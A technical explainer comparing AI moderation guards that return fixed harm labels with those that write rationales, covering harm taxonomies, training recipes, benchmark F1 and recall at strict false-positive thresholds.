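# Free-text explanations or fixed category labels in AI moderation: auditing, new kinds of harm and resistance to attack

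## What a moderation guard can return, and the three choices involved

A moderation guard is a model that checks whether each message between a user and an AI system is harmful. It is separate from the model that answers the user, so an operator can change the guard without retraining that model. Companies use guards to block dangerous requests, stop harmful answers before users see them, and keep a record of both.

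Some moderation guards return only a fixed label, either "safe" or "unsafe" or a category from a closed list. Others also return a rationale, which is free text justifying the verdict, and may name the harm with a term that isn't on a list (an open category). Anyone choosing between these designs has to weigh accuracy, speed, what a human reviewer will find in the log, and what an attacker could do with the extra text.

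The label-only pattern for chatbots dates from December 2023, when Meta released Llama Guard. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued that existing tools for moderating online posts suited chatbots badly because they did not distinguish what a user asks from what an assistant answers, and each enforced one fixed policy. Meta's team fine-tuned a language model to read a list of harms together with a conversation and output a verdict. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) still calls this the prevailing design and reports that current guards have between 1 and 9 billion parameters.

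An operator can place a guard in front of the assistant to check the user's prompt, behind it to check the response, or in both positions. The prompt and response can deserve opposite verdicts. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The prompt is safe but the response is criminal planning, so a guard that checked only prompts would let the exchange through. A single model can do both jobs. Llama Guard switches between them when the wording of its instructions changes. Some guards also report whether the assistant refused. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) explains that a guard could otherwise score a safe refusal as a violation.

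### What a harm taxonomy contains

A harm taxonomy is the list of categories that a guard learns in training or receives at the time of use. Each category needs guidelines as well as a name, because the name alone doesn't show which replies are violations. Inan and colleagues provide guidelines for each category, and under theirs for "Suicide & Self Harm", a reply to a user who expresses an intent to self-harm must link to appropriate health resources. Even an entirely supportive reply counts as a violation if it lacks such links.

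Llama Guard 3, which Meta released in July 2024, has 14 categories. According to the model card, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, 13 of them come from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Meta added the 14th to cover attacks on code interpreters, the tools that let an assistant run programs.

| Code | Category | What the definition covers |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Violent crimes | Unlawful violence against people or animals |
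| S2 | Non-violent crimes | Fraud, theft, arson, threats, drug crimes, unlicensed firearms, hacking |
| S3 | Sex-related crimes | Trafficking, assault, harassment, prostitution |
| S4 | Child sexual exploitation | Describing, enabling or endorsing the sexual abuse of children |
| S5 | Defamation | Verifiable falsehoods likely to damage a living person's reputation |
| S6 | Specialized advice | Financial, medical or legal advice; calling dangerous things safe |
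| S7 | Privacy | Nonpublic personal information that could put someone's security at risk |
| S8 | Intellectual property | Possible violations of a third party's rights |
| S9 | Indiscriminate weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons |
| S10 | Hate | Demeaning people for traits such as race, religion or disability |
| S11 | Suicide and self-harm | Encouraging suicide, self-injury or disordered eating |
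| S12 | Sexual content | Erotica |
| S13 | Elections | False information about how, when or where to vote |
| S14 | Code interpreter abuse | Denial-of-service attacks, container escapes, privilege escalation |

The categories vary a lot in breadth. S12 covers one thing, while S2 includes money laundering, arson and hacking, so a reviewer who sees "S2" in a log still has to work out which kind of crime was flagged. Meta also warns that S5, S8 and S13 may require up-to-date factual knowledge. The text of a claim about a living person, for example, does not show whether the claim is false. Coverage also differs between versions of the same guard. In *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Meta recommends the 8-billion-parameter version for developers who need S14, because it did not optimise the 1-billion version for that category.

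Other developers divide harm differently. The guard in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, has 28 categories under nine headings. They include science ethics and the corruption of minors but nothing on elections, so a false polling date falls under S13 in Llama Guard 3 and has no obvious category in Alibaba's list. These differences make guards hard to compare. Inan and colleagues add that two lists could use the same category names and still set different thresholds for what is allowed.

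### One prompt, five kinds of record

An example in *YuFeng-XGuard* shows how much the form of the output matters. An online marketplace bans restricted merchandise, which it defines to include "wildlife and hunting tools". A user asks for three selling points for a mousetrap, with emphasis on its ability to catch weasels. Mousetraps are ordinary household goods but weasels are wild animals, so the request is a borderline case.

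The marketplace's rule and the verdict are the same in every row of the table, and only the form of the output differs. The fourth row is condensed from the guard's published output, and the other rows are illustrations.

| Output form | What the log holds |
|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | Unsafe |
| Category from a list | Unsafe; category "a" (restricted merchandise) |
| Rationale, then verdict | "The user wants sales copy for a trap. Mousetraps are ordinary goods, but this copy must stress catching weasels, which are wild animals. The shop bans wildlife and hunting tools." Harmful |
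| Verdict, then rationale | Category "a", confidence 0.67. Then a paragraph: selling traps for wild animals could break wildlife laws in many places, and the request mentions no legal or ecological safeguards |
| Verdict, with an explanation only for audits | Harmful. If an auditor asks: "Requests marketing for a trap aimed at wild animals" |

A reviewer who sees only the verdict cannot tell whether the guard reacted to the trap, the weasels or something it misread. A category at least identifies a rule, but only one on the guard's list. Llama Guard 3's own list has no entry for restricted merchandise. The closest matches are the animal clause of S1 and the broad S2, so a guard using that list must assign the request to one of them or pass it as safe.

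GuardReasoner (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is a rationale-first guard, which means it writes out its reasoning before giving its verdict. The verdict is still binary. The guard marks the prompt as harmful or unharmful, does the same for the response, and records whether the assistant refused. If it names a new kind of harm, the name appears in the reasoning text rather than in a separate field.

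YuFeng-XGuard classifies content before explaining its decision. It generates a single token for the category, and that token's probability serves as the confidence score. It writes an explanation only if the operator lets it continue. *ThinkGuard* (2025) describes another guard, which learns from written critiques and also gives its label before the explanation. In the mousetrap case, the published explanation dwells on wildlife protection laws and local licensing, although the marketplace's definition bans wildlife and hunting tools without mentioning either. A seller who appealed a decision made under the marketplace's own rule would therefore get an argument about the law.

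The audit-only form keeps the everyday record short. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that does its intermediate work in numerical states instead of words and prints only labels. When someone wants an explanation, a separate small model generates one from those states and the text of the conversation, so the operator has to keep the conversation to get an explanation later. Na suggests a simpler variant, in which a label-only classifier runs all the time and another process writes a rationale afterwards for the cases that need an audit trail.

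An explanation can also be highlighted words instead of prose. The guard in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) highlights the words that contributed to its prediction. On the mousetrap request, it might highlight "catch weasels", which would arguably help a busy reviewer more than a paragraph.

### Three choices that often come bundled

The choice between an "explainable" guard and a "classifier" guard involves three decisions that a developer can make separately. Papers and product pages tend to present each type as a single design.

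One choice is whether the category list is closed or open. A guard can write free text and still use a closed list. For example, *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard for text, images, video and audio that returns a safety label, categories from a predefined set and a written critique in one structured output.

Another choice is whether the guard writes text before its verdict. A language model generates one token at a time, each depending on those before it, so a rationale can influence the label only if it comes first. Whether it does is an empirical question. Papers can blur this distinction. Zhu and colleagues list the label first and the critique last, yet they describe the critique as an intermediate representation of the model's decision process, which it could be only if the model wrote it before deciding. A guard that gives its label first can still learn from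 rationales during training. *YuFeng-XGuard* trains its model on the label and the explanation together, and argues that this nudges the model towards labels it can coherently justify.

The remaining choice is whether the rules are trained into the model's weights or supplied in its prompt. Na's label-only guard, LeanGuard, has them in its weights, so adding a rule requires retraining. A policy-conditioned guard takes the written rules as input each time it runs; *YuFeng-XGuard* gives Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard as examples.

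Whether a guard returns fixed labels or written reasons doesn't determine whether its rules are in the prompt, where an operator can change them, or in its weights. Llama Guard returns fixed labels, but its prompt contains the numbered categories with their descriptions. Inan and colleagues trained it to follow them by deleting the violated category from the prompt in some training examples and changing the correct answer to "safe". GuardReasoner writes several steps of reasoning, but its input contains only an instruction to reason, the user's prompt and the response, so its standard of harm comes from its training data. YuFeng-XGuard combines both approaches. Its prompt names the built-in categories, whose standards are in the weights, and includes a written definition of any rule the operator adds.

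| Guard | Categories | Written text | Where the rules sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | None beyond harmful/unharmful and refusal | None | Weights |
| Llama Guard | Closed list, replaceable | None | Prompt, after training on one set of guidelines |
| GuardReasoner | Binary labels; open categories inside the text | Before the verdict | Weights |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Closed list plus operator's additions | After the verdict, optional | Weights for built-in rules, prompt for added ones |
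| OMNIGUARD | Closed list | Critique, listed after the label | Prompt |
| REALGUARD | Binary labels | Only for audits, from a separate model | Weights |

This matters when someone reports that explanations made a guard better. Suppose a guard that writes reasons beats one that returns labels. An open list may have let it catch items that fit no category, or writing first may have given it more computation before it had to decide. Its rules may also have been closer to the ones the benchmark's annotators followed, in which case the text didn't cause the improvement. Na similarly criticizes published comparisons of reasoning guards because the models differ in architecture, scale, data and training objective as well as in reasoning.

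The 8-billion-parameter versions of GuardReasoner and Llama Guard 3 start from the same Llama 3.1 model, and Liu and colleagues report much higher scores for GuardReasoner. But Llama Guard 3 was trained on the MLCommons categories, while GuardReasoner was trained on the training portions of four datasets whose test portions appear in its evaluation. Some of the gap could come from GuardReasoner's familiarity with how those datasets' annotators assigned labels.

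Policy-conditioned guards raise a further difficulty because the tester has to choose the policy. For the evaluation in *YuFeng-XGuard*, Alibaba's team gave gpt-oss-safeguard the annotation standards they had written for their own model's training data. On a benchmark labelled under other standards, its score depends partly on that choice of policy. A clean comparison changes one thing at a time. Na does this by training the same base model on the same data with and without the reasoning, and Alibaba's team does it by running one model in both orders.

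### The case for written reasons

In January 2025, Liu and colleagues argued for free text by criticising the performance, explainability and generalisation of existing guards. They held that plain instruction tuning on labels limits a guard's ability to reason, and therefore its accuracy. They also objected that a classifier gives a result without explaining it. Their third complaint was that guards relying on hand-designed categories handle new types of harm poorly, whereas a guard that reasons in text can describe a harm nobody listed.

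The performance and generalisation claims are testable with labelled data. Explainability is slipperier, because the word covers at least three properties:

- Faithfulness is whether a rationale reflects what actually produced the verdict.
- Groundedness is whether what a rationale asserts about the content is true of the content.
- Plausibility is whether a rationale convinces a reader, true or not.

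A rationale can have one of these without the others. The mousetrap explanation would be ungrounded if it mentioned a request to ship the trap abroad, because the user made no such request. If the guard had reacted only to the word "trap", an explanation about protected weasels would be unfaithful, even if it described the request accurately. Either explanation might still persuade a tired moderator.

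Much of the early evidence concerns whether explanations are plausible. Liu and colleagues took cases where GuardReasoner disagreed with a benchmark's label, showed three annotators the model's prediction and explanation, and asked them to relabel each case. This can expose bad labels in the benchmark, but it can't show that the explanation caused the prediction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that human agreement is a crude proxy for explainability.

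### The case for fixed labels

The most obvious argument for labels is speed. A guard that checks every message delays every reply, and a label takes one token, or a single pass through a small classifier, while a rationale takes hundreds of tokens. Na argues that a label is enough because deciding whether an input is harmful is a bounded labelling decision, unlike the multi-step mathematical and symbolic problems where written reasoning has helped most.

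Fixed labels are also easy to count. An operator can compare this month's S2 total with last month's, or send everything in S11 to a specialist team. With open categories, one guard might label the mousetrap request "illegal wildlife trade" on Monday and "hunting equipment sales" on Tuesday, and someone has to decide whether those are the same category before counting them.

The operator also chooses a threshold, which is how high a label's probability must be before the system blocks anything. Meta takes Llama Guard 3's score from the probability of the first output token. YuFeng-XGuard allows a separate threshold for each category and treats a message as unsafe only if its confidence in the predicted category reaches that category's threshold. The mousetrap request scored 0.67. In its experiments, Alibaba's team used a threshold of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses, so the request is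 blocked at the prompt setting but would pass at 0.8. Guards that classify first keep the advantage of an adjustable threshold and can still provide an explanation, which is one reason to be wary of treating the debate as labels against explanations.

### Measuring a guard

The usual benchmark score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the guard flags). It is their harmonic mean:

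F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guard flags. Meta reports a recall of 0.931 and a false-positive rate of 0.040 for Llama Guard 3 on English responses. Suppose the same rates held on 10,000 messages of which 100 were harmful:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 93 | 7 | 100 |
| Harmless | 396 | 9,504 | 9,900 |

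Recall is 93/100, or 93%. The false-positive rate is 396/9,900, or 4%. Precision is only 93/489, about 19%, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by so much that even a low false-positive rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. F1 is about 0.32.

Meta's reported F1 for the same guard is 0.939, and the two figures differ only because the mix of messages is different. Meta's numbers imply that roughly 43% of its test responses were harmful, probably far more than most chatbots produce. F1 scores can be used to compare guards on the same benchmark, but they are a poor guide to how many innocent users a guard will block in actual use.

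For that reason, Na and others also report recall at 1% false positives. The tester raises the threshold until the guard flags at most 1% of harmless items (99 of the 9,900 here), then counts how many harmful items it still catches. The result depends only on how the scores rank the messages, so rescaling the scores doesn't change it. Ties and near-ties do affect it, because no threshold can separate harmful messages from several hundred harmless ones with the same near-certain score. Na argues that reasoning guards are prone to this because their confidence in the final verdict clusters near 0 or 1.

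## Training both kinds of guard and comparing their accuracy

Much of the evidence on whether written reasoning makes a guard more accurate comes from one training set, which Liu and colleagues built for GuardReasoner. Three other teams have since used it to test what the reasoning contributes. The way Liu's team built the set affects how to interpret all of those tests.

### How GuardReasoner learns to reason

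Liu and colleagues started with four public collections of prompts and responses that already had safety labels: WildGuardTrain (86,759 examples), BeaverTails (27,186), Aegis (10,798) and ToxicChat (2,801). For each example, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the prompt, the response and the correct labels, and told it to write the reasoning steps that lead to those labels. This produced 460,659 steps for 127,544 examples, an average of about 3.6 steps each.

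GPT-4o therefore justified answers it had already been given, without having to decide whether anything was harmful. It was instructed to keep its reasoning consistent with those answers. Where an annotator had chosen the wrong label, GPT-4o would have written an argument for that label, and the guard would have learned from it.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs. Liu and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.2 at 1 and 3 billion parameters (1B and 3B) and Llama 3.1 at 8B, and passed over the data three times. Training minimises this loss:

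L_SFT = −E[ log P_θ(R, Y | I, X, S) ]

- X is the user's prompt, S is the assistant's response, and I is a fixed instruction to reason and then classify.
- R is GPT-4o's rationale, and Y is the set of correct labels for prompt harm, response harm and refusal.
- θ stands for the guard's weights, and P_θ is the probability the guard gives to producing exactly that rationale and those labels.
- E is the average over the training set.

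The logarithm splits into two parts:

log P_θ(R, Y | I, X, S) = log P_θ(R | I, X, S) + log P_θ(Y | I, X, S, R)

The first part rewards the guard for imitating GPT-4o's prose, and the second rewards it for giving the right labels given that prose. The 8B guard writes about 260 tokens per query, while a label-only version writes about 17, so prose makes up more than nine tenths of what the guard learns to reproduce. The second part is also easy to learn, because the rationale in the training data always supports the label that follows.

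The last stage is preference training, which shows the guard a better and a worse output for the same input. To find useful inputs, Liu and colleagues sampled several outputs from the guard for each training example and kept the examples that produced both right and wrong labels. They trained three more guards on different subsets of the data and added the examples on which those guards wavered. This gave 23,000 pairs for the 1B model, 14,000 for the 3B and 15,000 for the 8B. The loss is a weighted form of direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for training on such pairs:

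L_pref = −E[ α × log σ(A − B) ]

A = β × log( P_θ(R⁺, Y⁺ | I, X, S) / P_ref(R⁺, Y⁺ | I, X, S) )

B = β × log( P_θ(R⁻, Y⁻ | I, X, S) / P_ref(R⁻, Y⁻ | I, X, S) )

- R⁺ and Y⁺ are the rationale and labels of a correct output, and R⁻ and Y⁻ are those of an incorrect one.
- P_ref is the probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the guard from before this stage.
- A measures how much more likely the correct output has become since then, and B does the same for the incorrect output.
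- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as A rises above B.
- β, set to 0.01, controls how strongly training holds the guard near the reference model. A value this low lets it move a long way.
- α is the weight of the example.

The weight is α = 1 + Norm(k_wrong − k_right, γ), where k_wrong and k_right are the numbers of wrong and right outputs among the samples. Norm rescales the difference to lie between −γ and γ, so with γ at 0.2, weights run from 0.8 to 1.2. An example weighs more than 1 if most of its samples were wrong and less than 1 if most were right. The hardest example can count at most one and a half times as much as the easiest, so the emphasis on hard examples is fairly gentle.

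An output counts as correct if its labels are correct. The loss does not depend on the quality of the rationale, so a poor rationale that ends in the right label is a positive example.

The two training stages took 30.5 GPU-hours for the 8B model, compared with 21.3 for a label-only version trained on the same number of examples. The 30.5 GPU-hours don't include generating the rationales with GPT-4o.

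Liu and colleagues tested on 13 benchmarks covering prompt harm, response harm and refusal. They averaged F1 within each task, weighting by the number of examples, and then averaged the three tasks. The 8B guard scored 84.09, the 3B 82.50 and the 1B 81.75. GPT-4o, the teacher model, scored 78.62 when told to reason step by step. Liu and colleagues emphasize a lead of almost 21 points over Llama Guard 3, but WildGuard, a 7B guard from the Allen Institute for AI that returns only labels, is a more informative comparison. It scored 81.96, about two points behind GuardReasoner's largest model and slightly ahead of its smallest.

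### LeanGuard's label-only recipe

LeanGuard, which Na released in June 2026, is built on ModernBERT-large, an encoder with 395 million parameters. It reads the whole conversation in one pass, so its representation of each word can draw on the words after it as well as those before, and it doesn't generate text. GuardReasoner is a decoder, which reads from left to right and generates text.

The encoder condenses the conversation into one list of numbers, h. Three linear heads, each a small matrix of weights, turn h into scores for the three questions GuardReasoner also answers: whether the request is harmful, whether the assistant complied and whether the response is harmful. The training loss is

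L = CE(W_req h, y_req) + CE(W_comp h, y_comp) + CE(W_resp h, y_resp)

where each W is a head, each y is the correct label, and CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the head gives to the correct label. A head that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that gives it 0.1 adds 2.30. All of the training signal goes to the labels. Na used the GuardReasoner data with the rationales removed and passed over it once.

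LeanGuard averaged 82.90 F1 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.26. Na scored the released GuardReasoner-1B with the same code and got 82.05. LeanGuard matched or beat GuardReasoner-1B on 9 of the 13 benchmarks. Trained on only a quarter of the examples, LeanGuard still reached 81.43.

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a second small encoder, a guard of 0.3 billion parameters from the company Fastino Labs. The guard reads the names of the tasks and labels along with the text and scores every label in one pass. It averaged 87.7 F1 on five prompt benchmarks, against 89.4 for the best of six guards with 7 to 27 billion parameters. On four response benchmarks it averaged 82.7, against 84.1 for the best larger guard.

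GLiGuard's results are uneven, though. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests resembling harmful ones, it scored 74.3 while WildGuard scored 94.7. Part of the reason may be its decision rule, which flags a text if either the safety label or any harm category indicates harm. On prompts, this rule raised GLiGuard's score by 4.3 points on a set of plainly dangerous requests and lowered it by 4.0 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark.

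These results show that a small label-only encoder can compete with a guard that reasons. They can't show that reasoning is useless, because the two guards differ in other ways too. For example, Na acknowledges that LeanGuard's base model is newer than GuardReasoner's.

### Removing only the reasoning

Na isolates the effect of the reasoning by comparing two versions of a single base model. One version learned to produce GuardReasoner's rationale and then the labels, while the other learned to produce only the labels. Both used the same optimiser and schedule, and Na repeated each version with three random seeds.

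| Base model | Parameters | F1 with reasoning | F1 with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (decoder) | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base (encoder-decoder) | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (encoder) | 395 million | not applicable | 82.90 |

On Llama, the two versions are indistinguishable. On T5, the version with reasoning scores seven points lower, but Na gives that result less weight because T5 may be bad at continuing from its own imperfect text. GuardReasoner's full method, with three passes and preference training, reached 82.05 on the same Llama base, 0.63 above the single-pass label-only version.

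Na reports standard deviations of up to 0.4 across seeds. If both Llama versions varied that much, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between them would extend about 0.9 points either way. The test therefore rules out a gain of several points under these training conditions, but not one of half a point. It also covers only one decoder size. Na's conclusion mentions 3B as well, but the evidence at that size is that GuardReasoner-3B (82.50) does not beat the encoder, and those two models also differ in architecture.

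### Why one test finds six points and another finds none

Liu and colleagues had run a similar test and found a large benefit, with training on rationales beating training on labels by 6.30 points at 1B. Both groups used the same Llama model and drew on the same four collections. Their scores with reasoning are almost the same, at 81.01 for Liu and colleagues and 81.35 for Na. The disagreement comes from the label-only baselines, which Liu and colleagues report as 74.71 and Na as 81.42.

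| GuardReasoner ablation at 1B | Prompt harm | Response harm | Refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, WildGuardTrain only | 62.96 | 72.05 | 87.96 | 74.32 |
| Labels, all four collections | 70.74 | 77.99 | 68.10 | 72.28 (printed as 74.71) |
| Rationales | 78.57 | 78.46 | 85.99 | 81.01 |
| Rationales, then preference training | 77.18 | 79.78 | 88.97 | 81.98 |

The printed average for the four-collection baseline, 74.71, looks like an error. Its three task scores average 72.28, which would make the gain from reasoning 8.7 points instead of 6.3.

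The average doesn't show how much the gain from reasoning varies by task. Compared with the four-collection baseline, reasoning adds 18 points on refusal, 8 on prompt harm and only half a point on response harm. Refusal is the easiest of the three tasks, and the label-only model trained on WildGuardTrain alone scored an F1 of 87.96 on it. Adding the other three collections lowered that to 68.10. At 8B, refusal F1 also fell, from 87.65 to 56.57.

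Something evidently went wrong when the baseline's training data was mixed, possibly because some labels were missing. Liu and colleagues use BeaverTails only to test response harm, and Aegis and ToxicChat only to test prompt harm, which suggests that those collections have no refusal labels. If a label-only model learned a default value for the missing labels, it would get worse at detecting refusals, and its lack of reasoning would not be the cause.

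A rough correction is to take the better of the two label-only scores on each task. This gives composite scores of 78.9 at 1B, 80.1 at 3B and 80.6 at 8B, and reduces the gain from rationales to between 1.8 and 2.8 points. No single model achieved these composites, but they are a fairer estimate of how well a guard trained only on labels can perform.

Even these baseline scores may be low. The 8B baseline trained only on WildGuardTrain scored 78.89, while WildGuard, from the team that released that dataset, scored 81.96 with an older 7B base model. The number of training steps could also matter. Na's single pass used batches of 16 examples, or about 8,000 weight updates. GuardReasoner's supervised stage made three passes with batches of 384, or about 1,000 updates. If Liu and colleagues kept those settings for their baseline, it may have trained too briefly, because each example has so few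 tokens to learn from.

Most of the 6.30 points therefore probably come from a weak baseline. Na's test is more reliable at 1B because it used repeated runs and matched settings. The preference stage adds a further 0.7 to 1.0 points in GuardReasoner's ablation. But Liu and colleagues did not give a label-only guard an equivalent second stage on hard examples, so that gain can't be attributed to the reasoning either.

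### Continuing from a guard that already reasons

A third set of controls comes from REALGUARD, the guard that does its intermediate work in numerical states instead of words. Liu and colleagues (a different group from GuardReasoner's) continued training the released GuardReasoner models in several ways on the same data.

| Mean F1 | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner as released | 81.67 | 82.52 | 83.95 |
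| Continued training on rationales | 82.04 | 82.78 | 83.61 |
| Continued training on labels only | 81.50 | 82.98 | 82.95 |
| REALGUARD, without its gradual curriculum | 82.18 | 84.03 | 83.97 |
| REALGUARD | 82.69 | 84.41 | 85.02 |

Guards trained with rationales scored 0.54 points higher than guards trained with labels at 1B parameters and 0.66 points higher at 8B, but 0.20 points lower at 3B. Each figure comes from one representative run, so differences this small may be noise.

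The advantage of rationales is also limited to the refusal task, where they lead by one to two points at every model size. On the two harm tasks combined, the label-only version is slightly ahead at 1B and 3B and level at 8B. On these results, an operator who needs a guard only to detect harm would not gain accuracy by choosing written rationales.

These controls test a narrower question than Na's, because every model in the table had already learned from rationales. The label-only version may have kept abilities it acquired while learning to write them. The results suggest that a guard can stop writing rationales without losing much accuracy, but they don't show whether a developer should train on rationales in the first place.

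REALGUARD beats both controls at all three sizes. Before giving its labels, it feeds its internal state back into itself an average of 1.6 to 3.3 times, depending on model size. Training replaces the written rationale with these states one task at a time, and skipping this gradual process lowers the score by 0.4 to 1.1 points. So some extra computation before the verdict may help even if written rationales don't. But the margin over ordinary classifiers is small. Averaged over three seeds, REALGUARD-8B scored 84.91, while the 4B version of Qwen3Guard, a guard from Alibaba that returns only labels, scored 84.52 in the same evaluation.

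### Recall when false alarms must be rare

F1 measures a guard's performance at one threshold, usually the default. An operator who can tolerate only a few false alarms will set a stricter threshold, where the results change considerably.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) at Apple fine-tuned an 8B Llama 3 model on the GuardReasoner data and ran it in two modes. In one, the guard wrote its reasoning before the label, and in the other, they made it give the label immediately. In both modes, the guard's score was the probability of the word "Unsafe" at the point where the label belongs. Because the weights are the same, the comparison isolates the effect of reasoning at the time of use.

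| Fine-tuned 8B guard, average over nine test sets | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| Recall at 0.1% false positives | 3.7% | 19.8% |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at 3% false positives | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall at 5% false positives | 46.0% | 62.6% |

Guards are more accurate with reasoning but perform worse at every strict setting. On two of the nine test sets, recall with reasoning was zero at a 1% false-positive rate.

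Even the accuracy gain from reasoning depends partly on the choice of threshold. Chegini and colleagues also report a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC was 0.884 without reasoning and 0.855 with it. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, turning reasoning off cut accuracy from 81% to 67% but raised AUROC from 0.921 to 0.950. The guard separated harmful from harmless items better without reasoning, but the default threshold of 0.5 was wrong for its scores. An operator who sets the threshold on sample data might recover much of the lost accuracy.

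Na found a similar gap. At a 1% false positive rate, LeanGuard had 44.8% recall and the reasoning guard had 10.1%. Some of the difference may come from the architecture, because the test compared an encoder with a decoder. The Apple result is stronger evidence about the effect of reasoning.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1% are harmful, and its operator sets the threshold so that the guard flags 1% of the harmless ones. With the Apple figures:

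| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Harmful requests caught | 1,380 | 4,000 |
| Harmful requests missed | 8,620 | 6,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12% | 29% |

Both guards give reviewers the same number of false alarms, but the guard without reasoning catches almost three times as many harmful requests. At its default threshold, the reasoning guard would catch about 7,700 of the 10,000 harmful requests and raise roughly 151,000 false alarms. Real traffic would give different numbers, because benchmarks contain many borderline cases and a live service has to use one threshold for everything.

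#### Why reasoning pushes scores to the extremes

In training, every rationale ends with the label it supports. A guard that has just explained why a request is dangerous will therefore give "Unsafe" a probability close to 1, whether or not the explanation was sound. That probability mostly measures how well the label agrees with the rationale, and is a poor measure of how doubtful the case was.

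A guard might judge a borderline request harmful in six out of ten attempts at reasoning about it. Without reasoning, its score should ideally be near 0.6. With reasoning, the guard writes one of those ten arguments and then scores the request at perhaps 0.99 or 0.01, so the score no longer shows that it was a close call. Chegini and colleagues found this pattern. With reasoning, most scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for wrong answers, and without it many more fell between 0.3 and 0.7. They also saw the score climb towards certainty as the guard wrote the reasoning that led to a false alarm.

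As a result, many scores are nearly tied at the top of the scale, which lowers a guard's recall at a strict threshold.

Fine-tuning on rationales seems to make this worse. Before fine-tuning, the same Llama model had 29.5% recall at 1% false positives with reasoning and 31.8% without. Afterwards, it had 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model that the Apple team used without any safety training, also did worse with reasoning, at 8.1% recall compared with 31.7% without it.

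#### Averaging the two modes

Chegini and colleagues propose running the guard with and without reasoning and averaging the two scores equally. Suppose a harmful and a harmless request both score 0.99 with reasoning, so no threshold can separate them. Without reasoning, the harmful request scores 0.80 and the harmless one 0.40. The averages are 0.895 and 0.695, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them. The reasoning score still contributes where it corrects a mistake, and the direct score restores the order of requests that reasoning scored almost the same.

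Their main demonstration uses a different task, checking whether the supplied documents support an answer. On one set of medical questions, QwQ-32B had 26.6% recall at a 1% false-positive rate without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% when they averaged the scores. So reasoning can also help at strict thresholds when it makes few false-positive errors to begin with.

For safety, they tried averaging on five general models without fine-tuning.

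| Model | Recall at 1% false positives, with reasoning | Without reasoning | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.5% | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Llama 8B | 29.5% | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 21.7% | 33.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 30.4% | 32.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 32B | 24.1% | 36.1% | 33.0% |

Averaging recovers most or all of the recall that reasoning loses, and in four of the five models its accuracy is at most 0.1 points below that of the better mode. But it rarely beats the direct score by much, and the guard still has to generate the reasoning. For a guard used only at a strict threshold, leaving the reasoning out takes less compute and works about as well. These results don't show how much averaging would recover for a fine-tuned guard, where the gap is widest.

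Two other remedies helped less. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its ToxicChat recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, but the direct mode generally still did better across the test sets. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked worse than using token probabilities. On several datasets, this method caught no unsafe content at a 1% false positive rate, apparently because the model kept giving the same few numbers, which created ties.

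### Whether the benchmarks are too easy

Defenders of reasoning guards can reply that these tests don't need reasoning. Na accepts this as one possible reading of the results. The other is that nobody has established that moderation needs reasoning at all.

Some evidence suggests that the tests are easy. A single weighted sum of the encoder's internal numbers separates harmful from harmless items with an AUROC of 0.926, and LeanGuard matches GuardReasoner-1B even when it reads only the first 512 tokens. A rationale derived from the input adds no new information. It can only make the answer easier to compute, so it helps little when one pass already computes the answer well. Na expects reasoning to be worthwhile where a policy has several steps, where rules combine, or where the guard has to look something up, but the standard benchmarks contain few such cases.

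But average scores have stalled in the low to mid 80s, which is odd for an easy test. Disputed labels probably explain part of this. When Liu and colleagues had annotators recheck the cases where GuardReasoner-8B disagreed with the benchmarks, its average rose from 84.09 to 90.98. This method favors GuardReasoner-8B, because the annotators saw its explanations and rechecked only its apparent errors. The corrected labels raised Llama Guard 3's scores much less, by one to two points on the harm tasks. Still, if even half of the corrections were right, the labeling errors affect scores by more than the guards differ from one another.

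Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content that may or may not be harmful depending on the policy. In REALGUARD's evaluation, counting those items as harmless instead of harmful raised the 4B model's F1 on prompts from 76.55 to 83.71. That seven-point change is many times larger than the effect of reasoning in Na's Llama test. A benchmark with labels this uncertain is poorly suited to detecting a modest benefit from reasoning.

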